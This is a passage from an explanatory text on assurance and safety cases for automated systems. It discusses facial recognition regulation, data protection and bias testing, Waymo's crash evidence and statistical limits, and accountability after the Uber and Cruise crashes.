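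The government announced new legislation on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force, a statutory code of practice, and rigorous independent testing for bias. The department has also paid to triple the number of camera vans. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in six months and that crime there fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are evidence that the cameras found wanted people, but without a comparison area the fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras reduced it.

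The Home Office says that a new tool for searching photographs, due in 2027, is "without bias". That is a stronger claim than any test can support. A laboratory can report that it found no significant difference between particular groups at a particular threshold.

Two weeks later Parliament had still not received the bill. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but noted that practice differed between forces. He also asked who would judge whether a given use was effective and acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

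### Turning a data protection policy into claims

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a police force or other law enforcement body must comply with the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation places a similar duty on other organisations. An assurance case is a natural way to demonstrate compliance, because each part of a data protection policy can become a claim with its own evidence.

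CrackSort, the imaginary program that ranks footbridges for inspection, has a small data protection problem because inspectors' photographs can include people crossing the bridges. The council is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The supplier is a processor, which handles the data on the council's instructions. If the supplier also used the photographs to improve the product it sells to other councils, it would become a controller for that purpose and need its own legal basis.

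| Part of the policy | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | The council has a legal basis for every use of the photographs, including testing | A legal assessment that covers each use separately |
| Roles | The supplier uses the photographs only as the council instructs | The contract, and an inspection of the supplier's systems |
| Minimisation | The council keeps no recognisable faces | A test of the camera app's face blurring on a sample of photographs |
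| Retention | The council deletes photographs on schedule | Deletion logs, and a search of the backups |
| Access | Only named staff can open the photographs | Access logs, and a test in which someone else tries |
| Impact assessment | The council found and reduced the risks to passers-by before it started | A dated assessment, and a list of what the council changed because of it |

A policy alone is not evidence for most of these claims. South Wales Police, for example, had a clear retention schedule under which it would delete unmatched faces immediately and watchlists within 24 hours, and keep match reports and camera footage for 31 days. Only a check of the system can establish that the force kept to this schedule.

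Changes made for privacy can also affect safety. If the camera app blurs a passer-by's face, it may blur a crack in the parapet behind them, so the council would have to repeat its accuracy test with the blurring switched on.

The regulator, the ICO, recommends this kind of argument in *Annexe 5* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The annexe tells organisations to start with goals such as fairness or safety and support them with claims, arguments and evidence. It suggests that suppliers offer customers this material before a sale, and that organisations keep commercially or personally sensitive evidence in a store open only to certain assessors. NEC could have used such a store to let an independent laboratory examine its training data without publishing it. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of changes to data protection law.

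The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has developed a fuller method called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) extends safety cases to goals such as fairness and explainability. A team first considers which ethical goals its project affects, then takes action throughout the system's design, development and use, and finally justifies the result in an argument that others can question. The institute provides a free tool for drawing the argument.

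One of their examples is software that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. A fairness case for it might include the claim that the predictions are equally accurate for Black and white patients, with the error rates for each group as evidence. It would also have to address whether some patients are missing from the records because they find it hard to see a doctor, since comparing error rates would not reveal their absence.

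Burr and colleagues want the people affected by a system to help examine the argument. They warn that organisations can treat a risk assessment as a compliance exercise for an expert to complete. The same could happen to an impact assessment. Their two case studies illustrate the method but do not test whether it makes software fairer. The method is also not fully independent of York's work on safety cases, since a York programme funded the project and Ibrahim Habli is a co-author.

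### When privacy gets in the way of safety

Bridges exposed a conflict between protecting privacy and testing for bias that better paperwork cannot remove. The force deleted the facial data of passers-by to protect them, so it could not find out whether its software treated them equally. Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires recording people's ethnicity, which the law treats as especially sensitive.

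Monitoring creates a similar conflict because it needs logs. If South Wales Police stopped someone after a match, deleted the match report after 31 days and received a complaint in the sixth week, investigators would not have the report. A hospital needs some recordings to find what an AI scribe omitted. Data recorders in automated vehicles can help explain a crash, but they can also reveal where someone has been. One compromise is to delete most records quickly, keep a small random sample for longer, and preserve everything connected with a complaint or accident.

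The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, to examine their data for harmful bias and correct it. Article 10(5) of the original Act let them use sensitive data for this in exceptional cases. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. Its stated reason is that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system.

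The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the use of sensitive data only where it is "strictly necessary" for finding and correcting bias. Six conditions apply:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation uses state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation;
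- only authorised people can open the data, and the organisation documents their access;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a permits but does not require the organisations it newly covers to test for bias, and this permission came before the Act's main duties. High-risk systems in areas such as biometrics and policing have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those covered by product safety laws have until 2 August 2028, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act does not bind British police forces.

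Two of the conditions can make good assurance harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from giving its sensitive test data to an independent laboratory, although the laboratory could test the software on data it had lawfully collected itself. The deletion rule may also leave a company without a suitable test set when it updates the model a year later. The company could set a retention period that covers planned updates, but it would have to justify keeping the data that long.

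The first condition concerns whether other data would do, a question the Royal Free also faced. The main technical options all have limits, so the answer depends on the test.

| Option | How it helps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Nobody needs to use a real person's record | The program that generates it may leave out the unusual cases that cause errors |
| Anonymised data | Researchers can share it more freely | A face that software can still recognise is not anonymous |
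| Pseudonymised data | Testers can link errors to ethnicity without seeing names | It is still personal data, because somebody can reconnect the names |
| Consenting volunteers | They can state their own ethnicity and agree to the test | They may differ from an ordinary crowd, and there may be too few of them |
| Counts by group | An organisation can monitor error rates after deleting the faces | Somebody must assign each person to a group first, and nobody can check the decision later |

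Testing police cameras on volunteers is probably the best starting point, but a small test can miss a serious problem. If 300 Black volunteers walk past a camera and none sets off a false alert, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Among 10,000 Black passers-by, that rate would produce about 100 false alerts.

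## Waymo's driverless cars: evidence about rare accidents

Small tests can miss serious problems in both police cameras and driverless cars, but driverless cars need far larger tests because road deaths are very rare per mile. A car several times as dangerous as a human driver could drive millions of miles without causing a death.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By June 2026 the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Engineers class them as "Level 4", meaning that they do all the driving but only within set conditions, such as certain roads and weather. These conditions are called the car's operational design domain.

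### How Waymo builds its safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's method. The top claim is that the driverless taxi service has an "absence of unreasonable risk", a standard from American vehicle safety law. The claim covers the whole service, including the staff who advise cars remotely and those who help at the roadside.

Waymo divides the hazards beneath this claim into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the car's design, such as a blind spot left by badly placed sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi fleet, and include a malicious person getting into a car.

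Each layer needs acceptance criteria. For driving behaviour, Waymo checks that its criteria together cover five questions:

- How severe could the harm be?
- Did the Waymo car start the conflict, or did another road user?
- Is the car obeying traffic law, avoiding a conflict or avoiding a collision?
- Is the car working normally, or does it have a fault?
- Does the criterion judge single events or only averages?

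The question about averages matters because a car with a very low crash rate could still get one unusual situation wrong every time.

For every criterion, Waymo's writers have to argue that it is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. They do this in a table with columns for limitations and rejected alternatives. Favarò and colleagues added those columns to counter confirmation bias, and cite Nancy Leveson's criticisms as a reason.

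A second paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), lists the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases new software. They include cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic law and how often cars get stuck and block a road. The specialist in charge of each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on mileage or a gradual rollout.

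At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop the methods write the safety case, the owners of the methods check it for accuracy, and another employee reviews it for bias. This is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but all of these people work for Waymo.

Waymo has published its method, criteria, approval process, mileage and crash data. It has not published the full safety case, the evidence in it or most of the targets a release must meet. The 2023 paper calls itself "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders can therefore check how often Waymo's cars crash, but not whether the company had good reason to expect that rate when it released the software.

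### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability, p, of causing a death in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives n miles without causing one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The same rule gives the 1% limit for 300 volunteers walking past a police camera.

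In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to show that they were safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their best-known example, which starts from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would need to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to do this. Even then, the developer would have shown only that its cars were no worse than human drivers. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

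Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car went on sale. The rule of three is optimistic because it assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the car never changes. A million miles on quiet suburban roads would provide little evidence about safety in a crowded city centre.

### Minor crashes and simulation

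Counting more frequent events provides evidence sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes are much more common than severe ones, so their rate can be measured over fewer miles. With 6.1 million miles of driving supervised by trained operators, Waymo could detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor crashes. This rate helps in judging the risk of severe crashes only if cars with fewer minor crashes also have fewer severe ones, which may not be true. A very cautious car might rarely have minor crashes but fail badly at high speed.

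Waymo also uses simulation to predict the crash rate before a release, combining real crashes with simulated versions of events that could have become crashes. It also tests the software in conflicts that other road users start, and compares the results with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. That is a harder standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

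Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in place of the people involved. Waymo reports on its safety data hub that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is more informative, because software that keeps to the speed limit and can't be drunk will avoid many crashes caused by speeding or drunk drivers almost by definition.

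Simulations of past crashes are also limited because they test whether software avoids the mistakes people make, while the software may make other mistakes that don't appear in records of human crashes.

### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Those involving an injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag went off were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven types was significantly more common for Waymo.

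Waymo has since extended the comparison on its data hub, using the same methods on nearly five times as many miles. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
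|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. This is not surprising, since even a very good driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

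The 95% reduction comes from about three serious crashes, compared with an expected 58. Chance could easily have produced one crash or six instead of three, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

### How to count human crashes

The "expected" column depends on a human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers built from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive. They limited the data to passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

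Researchers comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers had to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

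People also leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo must report its own to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The researchers therefore assumed that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raised the human benchmark to match. Without this correction, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark. They made no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything favours human drivers.

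Waymo's method leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two cars behind it swerved into each other, the crash would not count against it. The researchers leave these crashes out because police records for human drivers don't count vehicles that weren't touched either.

### An independent comparison

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of the 736 crashes in their final sample.

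Waymo cars driving without a human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compared the mix of crash types across all driverless car companies, without using mileage. Its results are also consistent with a large reduction in crashes at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

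Teoh and colleagues found much less certain results for some cities and crash types. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although Waymo had driven few miles there. Three crashes involved cyclists, too few to say whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

Waymo's estimated safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's hub lists 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Correcting their figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets its taxis use. With the corrected benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes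 would be about 64%, not 90%. Waymo's choice is reasonable, because a taxi that works downtown should be compared with other cars downtown. But the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentage.

The independent study still relied on Waymo for the number of miles its cars had driven. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and Waymo was the only company to publish enough for a comparison. However, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers.

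About half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That cannot explain the whole result, because Waymo reports a similar reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside.

Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so limiting the comparison to recent cars made little difference. Nobody has a good count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can be compared with them only in simulation. As Teoh and colleagues write, a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

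### Can deaths be compared yet?

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, close to RAND's 275 million, but says it has not driven enough to compare deaths. Its hub groups deaths with serious injuries.

RAND's figure is also the wrong target for Waymo because it uses a national death rate that includes freeways. The data from Teoh and colleagues give a closer benchmark, about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-freeway roads in the same areas. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the study's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

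The same rate predicts about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any crash for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. A difference between three and six could easily be luck, but zero or one fatal crashes would be hard to explain that way. This estimate is rough, because the cities differ and Waymo's mix of cities has changed. It still suggests that a useful comparison of fatal crashes may soon be possible, and Waymo could help by publishing them separately.

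### New software, new places

Waymo's hub pools 271.3 million miles across every software release since the service began, because dividing the record by release would leave too few crashes in each part. The pooled figures are good evidence about the company's past performance but weaker evidence about its newest release.

The rule of three shows how much weaker the evidence is for a single software version. Quartz (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added about 4 million miles a week in the next three months. If Waymo replaced its software after four weeks, the old version would have driven about 16 million miles. Even if nobody had died, its death rate could still be as high as 17 times the national human rate. Four weeks without a serious-injury crash would be just enough to show that the version was no worse than human drivers on that measure,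 but by then Waymo would have replaced it.

Most of the software stays the same after a small update, so some of the earlier driving record still applies. Engineers have to judge how much, and the safety case has to justify their judgement. Waymo's gradual rollouts limit how many people a bad release could harm before somebody notices.

The crash record may also not apply to new places. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how safely the cars drive on it. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little and crashes happen at higher speeds. Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million of the miles. In the paper on release decisions, Favarò and colleagues describe dividing the permitted mileage between cities according to how well Waymo understands conditions in each.

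### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating its software on 17 November, and filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026).

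The update may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The cars sometimes slowed or stopped at first, then drove past the bus. NHTSA is still examining whether the update was adequate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, and that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

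The cars could have improved even though most of the incidents came after the update. If they had illegally passed stopped buses 10 times in 10,000 encounters before the update and 15 times in 40,000 encounters after it, most of the violations would have come later, but the rate would have fallen by more than half. To judge the update's actual effect, the regulator needs to know how often the cars met a stopped bus before and after it. Even if the rate fell, continued violations would contradict a claim that the update had solved the problem.

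A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, so the fleet could have the excellent record shown on Waymo's hub and still have a dangerous fault around children. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One such crash is weak evidence of the overall crash rate, but it may reveal a situation that the car handles badly.

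### Numbers that test a claim

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, offers a way to find such faults before they cause a crash. It lists topics that a safety case should cover but does not prescribe how to write one. It also calls for safety performance indicators, each of which ties a claim in the safety case to a number that the company monitors while the cars are in use, with a threshold fixed in advance. If the number crosses the threshold, the breach is a defeater, a reason to doubt the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. The company then has to correct the car or the claim.

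Favarò and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm, from leading indicators, which pick up the behaviour that may lead to it. A driverless taxi company might use these:

| Claim | Number to watch | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops for school buses | Illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus | Leading |
| The car gives cyclists enough room | Passes closer than an agreed distance, per 1,000 cyclists overtaken | Leading |
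| The car rarely blocks traffic | Minutes stopped in a live lane per 1,000 miles | Leading |
| The car injures fewer people than human drivers would | Injury crashes per million miles | Lagging |

Leading indicators provide evidence much sooner. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would support the claim, and a large fleet might have that many encounters in weeks.

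Choosing the right indicators is difficult. A company that never thought about school buses would not have an indicator for them, and a leading indicator may have little connection with actual injuries. Waymo's release criteria include targets for obeying traffic law, some measured per encounter. Because Waymo keeps most of its targets private, outsiders cannot tell whether the school bus violations meant it had missed a target, or whether it had set one for school buses at all.

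### What outsiders have examined

Waymo reports that an independent auditor checked its remote assistance programme, in which staff advise cars in ambiguous situations, and found that it followed good industry practice. The audit is useful evidence about one operational hazard, but it does not cover the driving software or the safety case as a whole.

An outside driving test could fill part of the gap. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The program showed only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed previously unknown weaknesses in how the program handled dangerous situations.

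A test like this can catch a poor system before it reaches the public. It would be less useful for distinguishing a good system from a slightly better one, because serious failures would again be too rare to count. For a fleet like Waymo's, an independent reviewer would learn more from the unpublished targets, the indicators for each release and the Safety Board's reasons for approving it.

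## The Uber and Cruise crashes: who answers for an automated system

A safety case should show who is responsible when a crash injures someone, which a low crash rate cannot do. It therefore needs an accountability chain, meaning the named people and organisations, from developer to operator, who each answer for part of the system's safety. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, both had gaps in this chain. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco.

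### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software was approaching at about 44 mph. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

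| Seconds before impact | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, because it predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Made the same two predictions in turn |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
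| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed in such places, because it trained its operators to watch for them, but it had not dealt with the hazard in the software.

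Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a separate track test with a dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down considerably.

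Without that braking, Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez, who had spent about a third of the drive looking down. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

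Uber's management had made inattention more likely. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, a problem the NTSB calls automation complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so it could not tell how common the problem was. Its self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job.

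### One prosecution

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. The attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that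 her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the show. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, but the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the company that built it.

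The description only partly fits Vasquez. She broke a rule she had been taught, and she could have watched the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation, but two to four seconds is enough time for an attentive driver. A better defence is that Uber gave her a job that people do badly, took away the colleague who might have noticed the phone, and rarely checked on her. Convicting her corrected none of this. Uber did more to correct it by putting a second person back in the car, monitoring operators' attention in real time, leaving Volvo's braking switched on, and creating a separate safety department.

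### The San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023 a Nissan driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, threw her into the next lane and fled. A driverless Cruise taxi in that lane ran into her at about 19 mph and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. In a blog post, Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable, but the taxi could have avoided dragging her because it had already stopped.

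Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to explain the second movement and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission. Exponent found that just before the impact the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to pull over. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

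### What Cruise told people

By 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager had worked out from the car's data that it had probably moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including senior executives, knew about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that day. Staff preparing to meet NHTSA called the movement the "biggest issue" in their notes. In the meeting they played a video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. They had decided to show the video without commentary and wait for questions. Cruise took the same approach with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the company's driverless permit. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even after senior members of the press team knew otherwise.

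NHTSA also requires written reports that describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it later said he had not known about the dragging, but Cruise's deputy general counsel, who had to approve the draft, did know. The ten-day update, which the paralegal filed without a lawyer's review, also left it out. Cruise included the dragging in its 30-day report, after consulting General Motors.

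On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit. The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

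Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after their meeting, which supports this conclusion. But the law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview the regulators, and could not determine which video the DMV had seen.

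Ten months later, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion and suggests that even a critical internal investigation needs an outside check. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors normally drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms of such an agreement. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, and CarPro reports that the agency also required a plan for better crash reporting.

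### Where the chains broke

| Link in the chain | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its engineers delayed hard braking and relied on the operator in emergencies | Its engineers built software that mistook a frontal collision for a side collision |
| Supplier or owner | Volvo enabled Uber to switch off the car's own emergency braking | General Motors left Cruise largely independent but pressed for a fuller account in the 30-day report |
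| Operator | One employee had to watch the road and record unusual events | Contractors monitored the car remotely, but Cruise did not interview them until about a week later |
| Safety staff | The head of operations doubled as safety manager | Safety staff and engineers raised the question of grounding the fleet, but the decision was not theirs |
| Executives | Management cut the crew to one and seldom checked on operators | The chief executive and chief operating officer kept the cars running and disbanded the crisis team within a day |
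| Regulator | Arizona did not review safety plans before testing, and NHTSA's scheme for submitting them was voluntary | The DMV could suspend the permit but depended on Cruise for the facts |

In Tempe, Vasquez was responsible for preventing a crash but had no say over the braking software or the size of the crew. The managers who did have a say had no formal safety plan setting out who should assess the combined risk. At Cruise, the people who understood the crash could not ground the fleet, and a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote the official account of the crash.

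### The same gap in medicine

In 2020, Habli and colleagues argued that doctors using the AI Clinician, the program that recommends sepsis treatment, could be in a similar position. They started from the view, held by many philosophers, that people are morally responsible for an action only if they control it and understand it and its likely consequences well enough. A doctor who follows the AI Clinician's advice makes the final decision, but can't control how the program reaches its recommendation and may be unable to find out the reason for a particular dose.

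The program therefore adds little if the doctor in charge works out the right treatment independently, but if the doctor accepts its advice without doing so, both conditions become weaker. Habli and colleagues wanted judgements of responsibility to include developers and safety engineers too. But these people cannot fully predict the program's behaviour on a ward either, so nobody involved clearly meets both conditions. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

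Doctors already rely on many things they can't fully explain, such as laboratory tests and some drugs, and we still hold doctors responsible for using these sensibly. A doctor could also check only whether a recommended dose is plausible, which takes less time than working out the whole treatment. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on evidence that the tool is reliable. Doctors can trust a blood test because somebody has measured how often it is wrong, but nobody has comparable evidence for the AI Clinician's recommendations on real patients.

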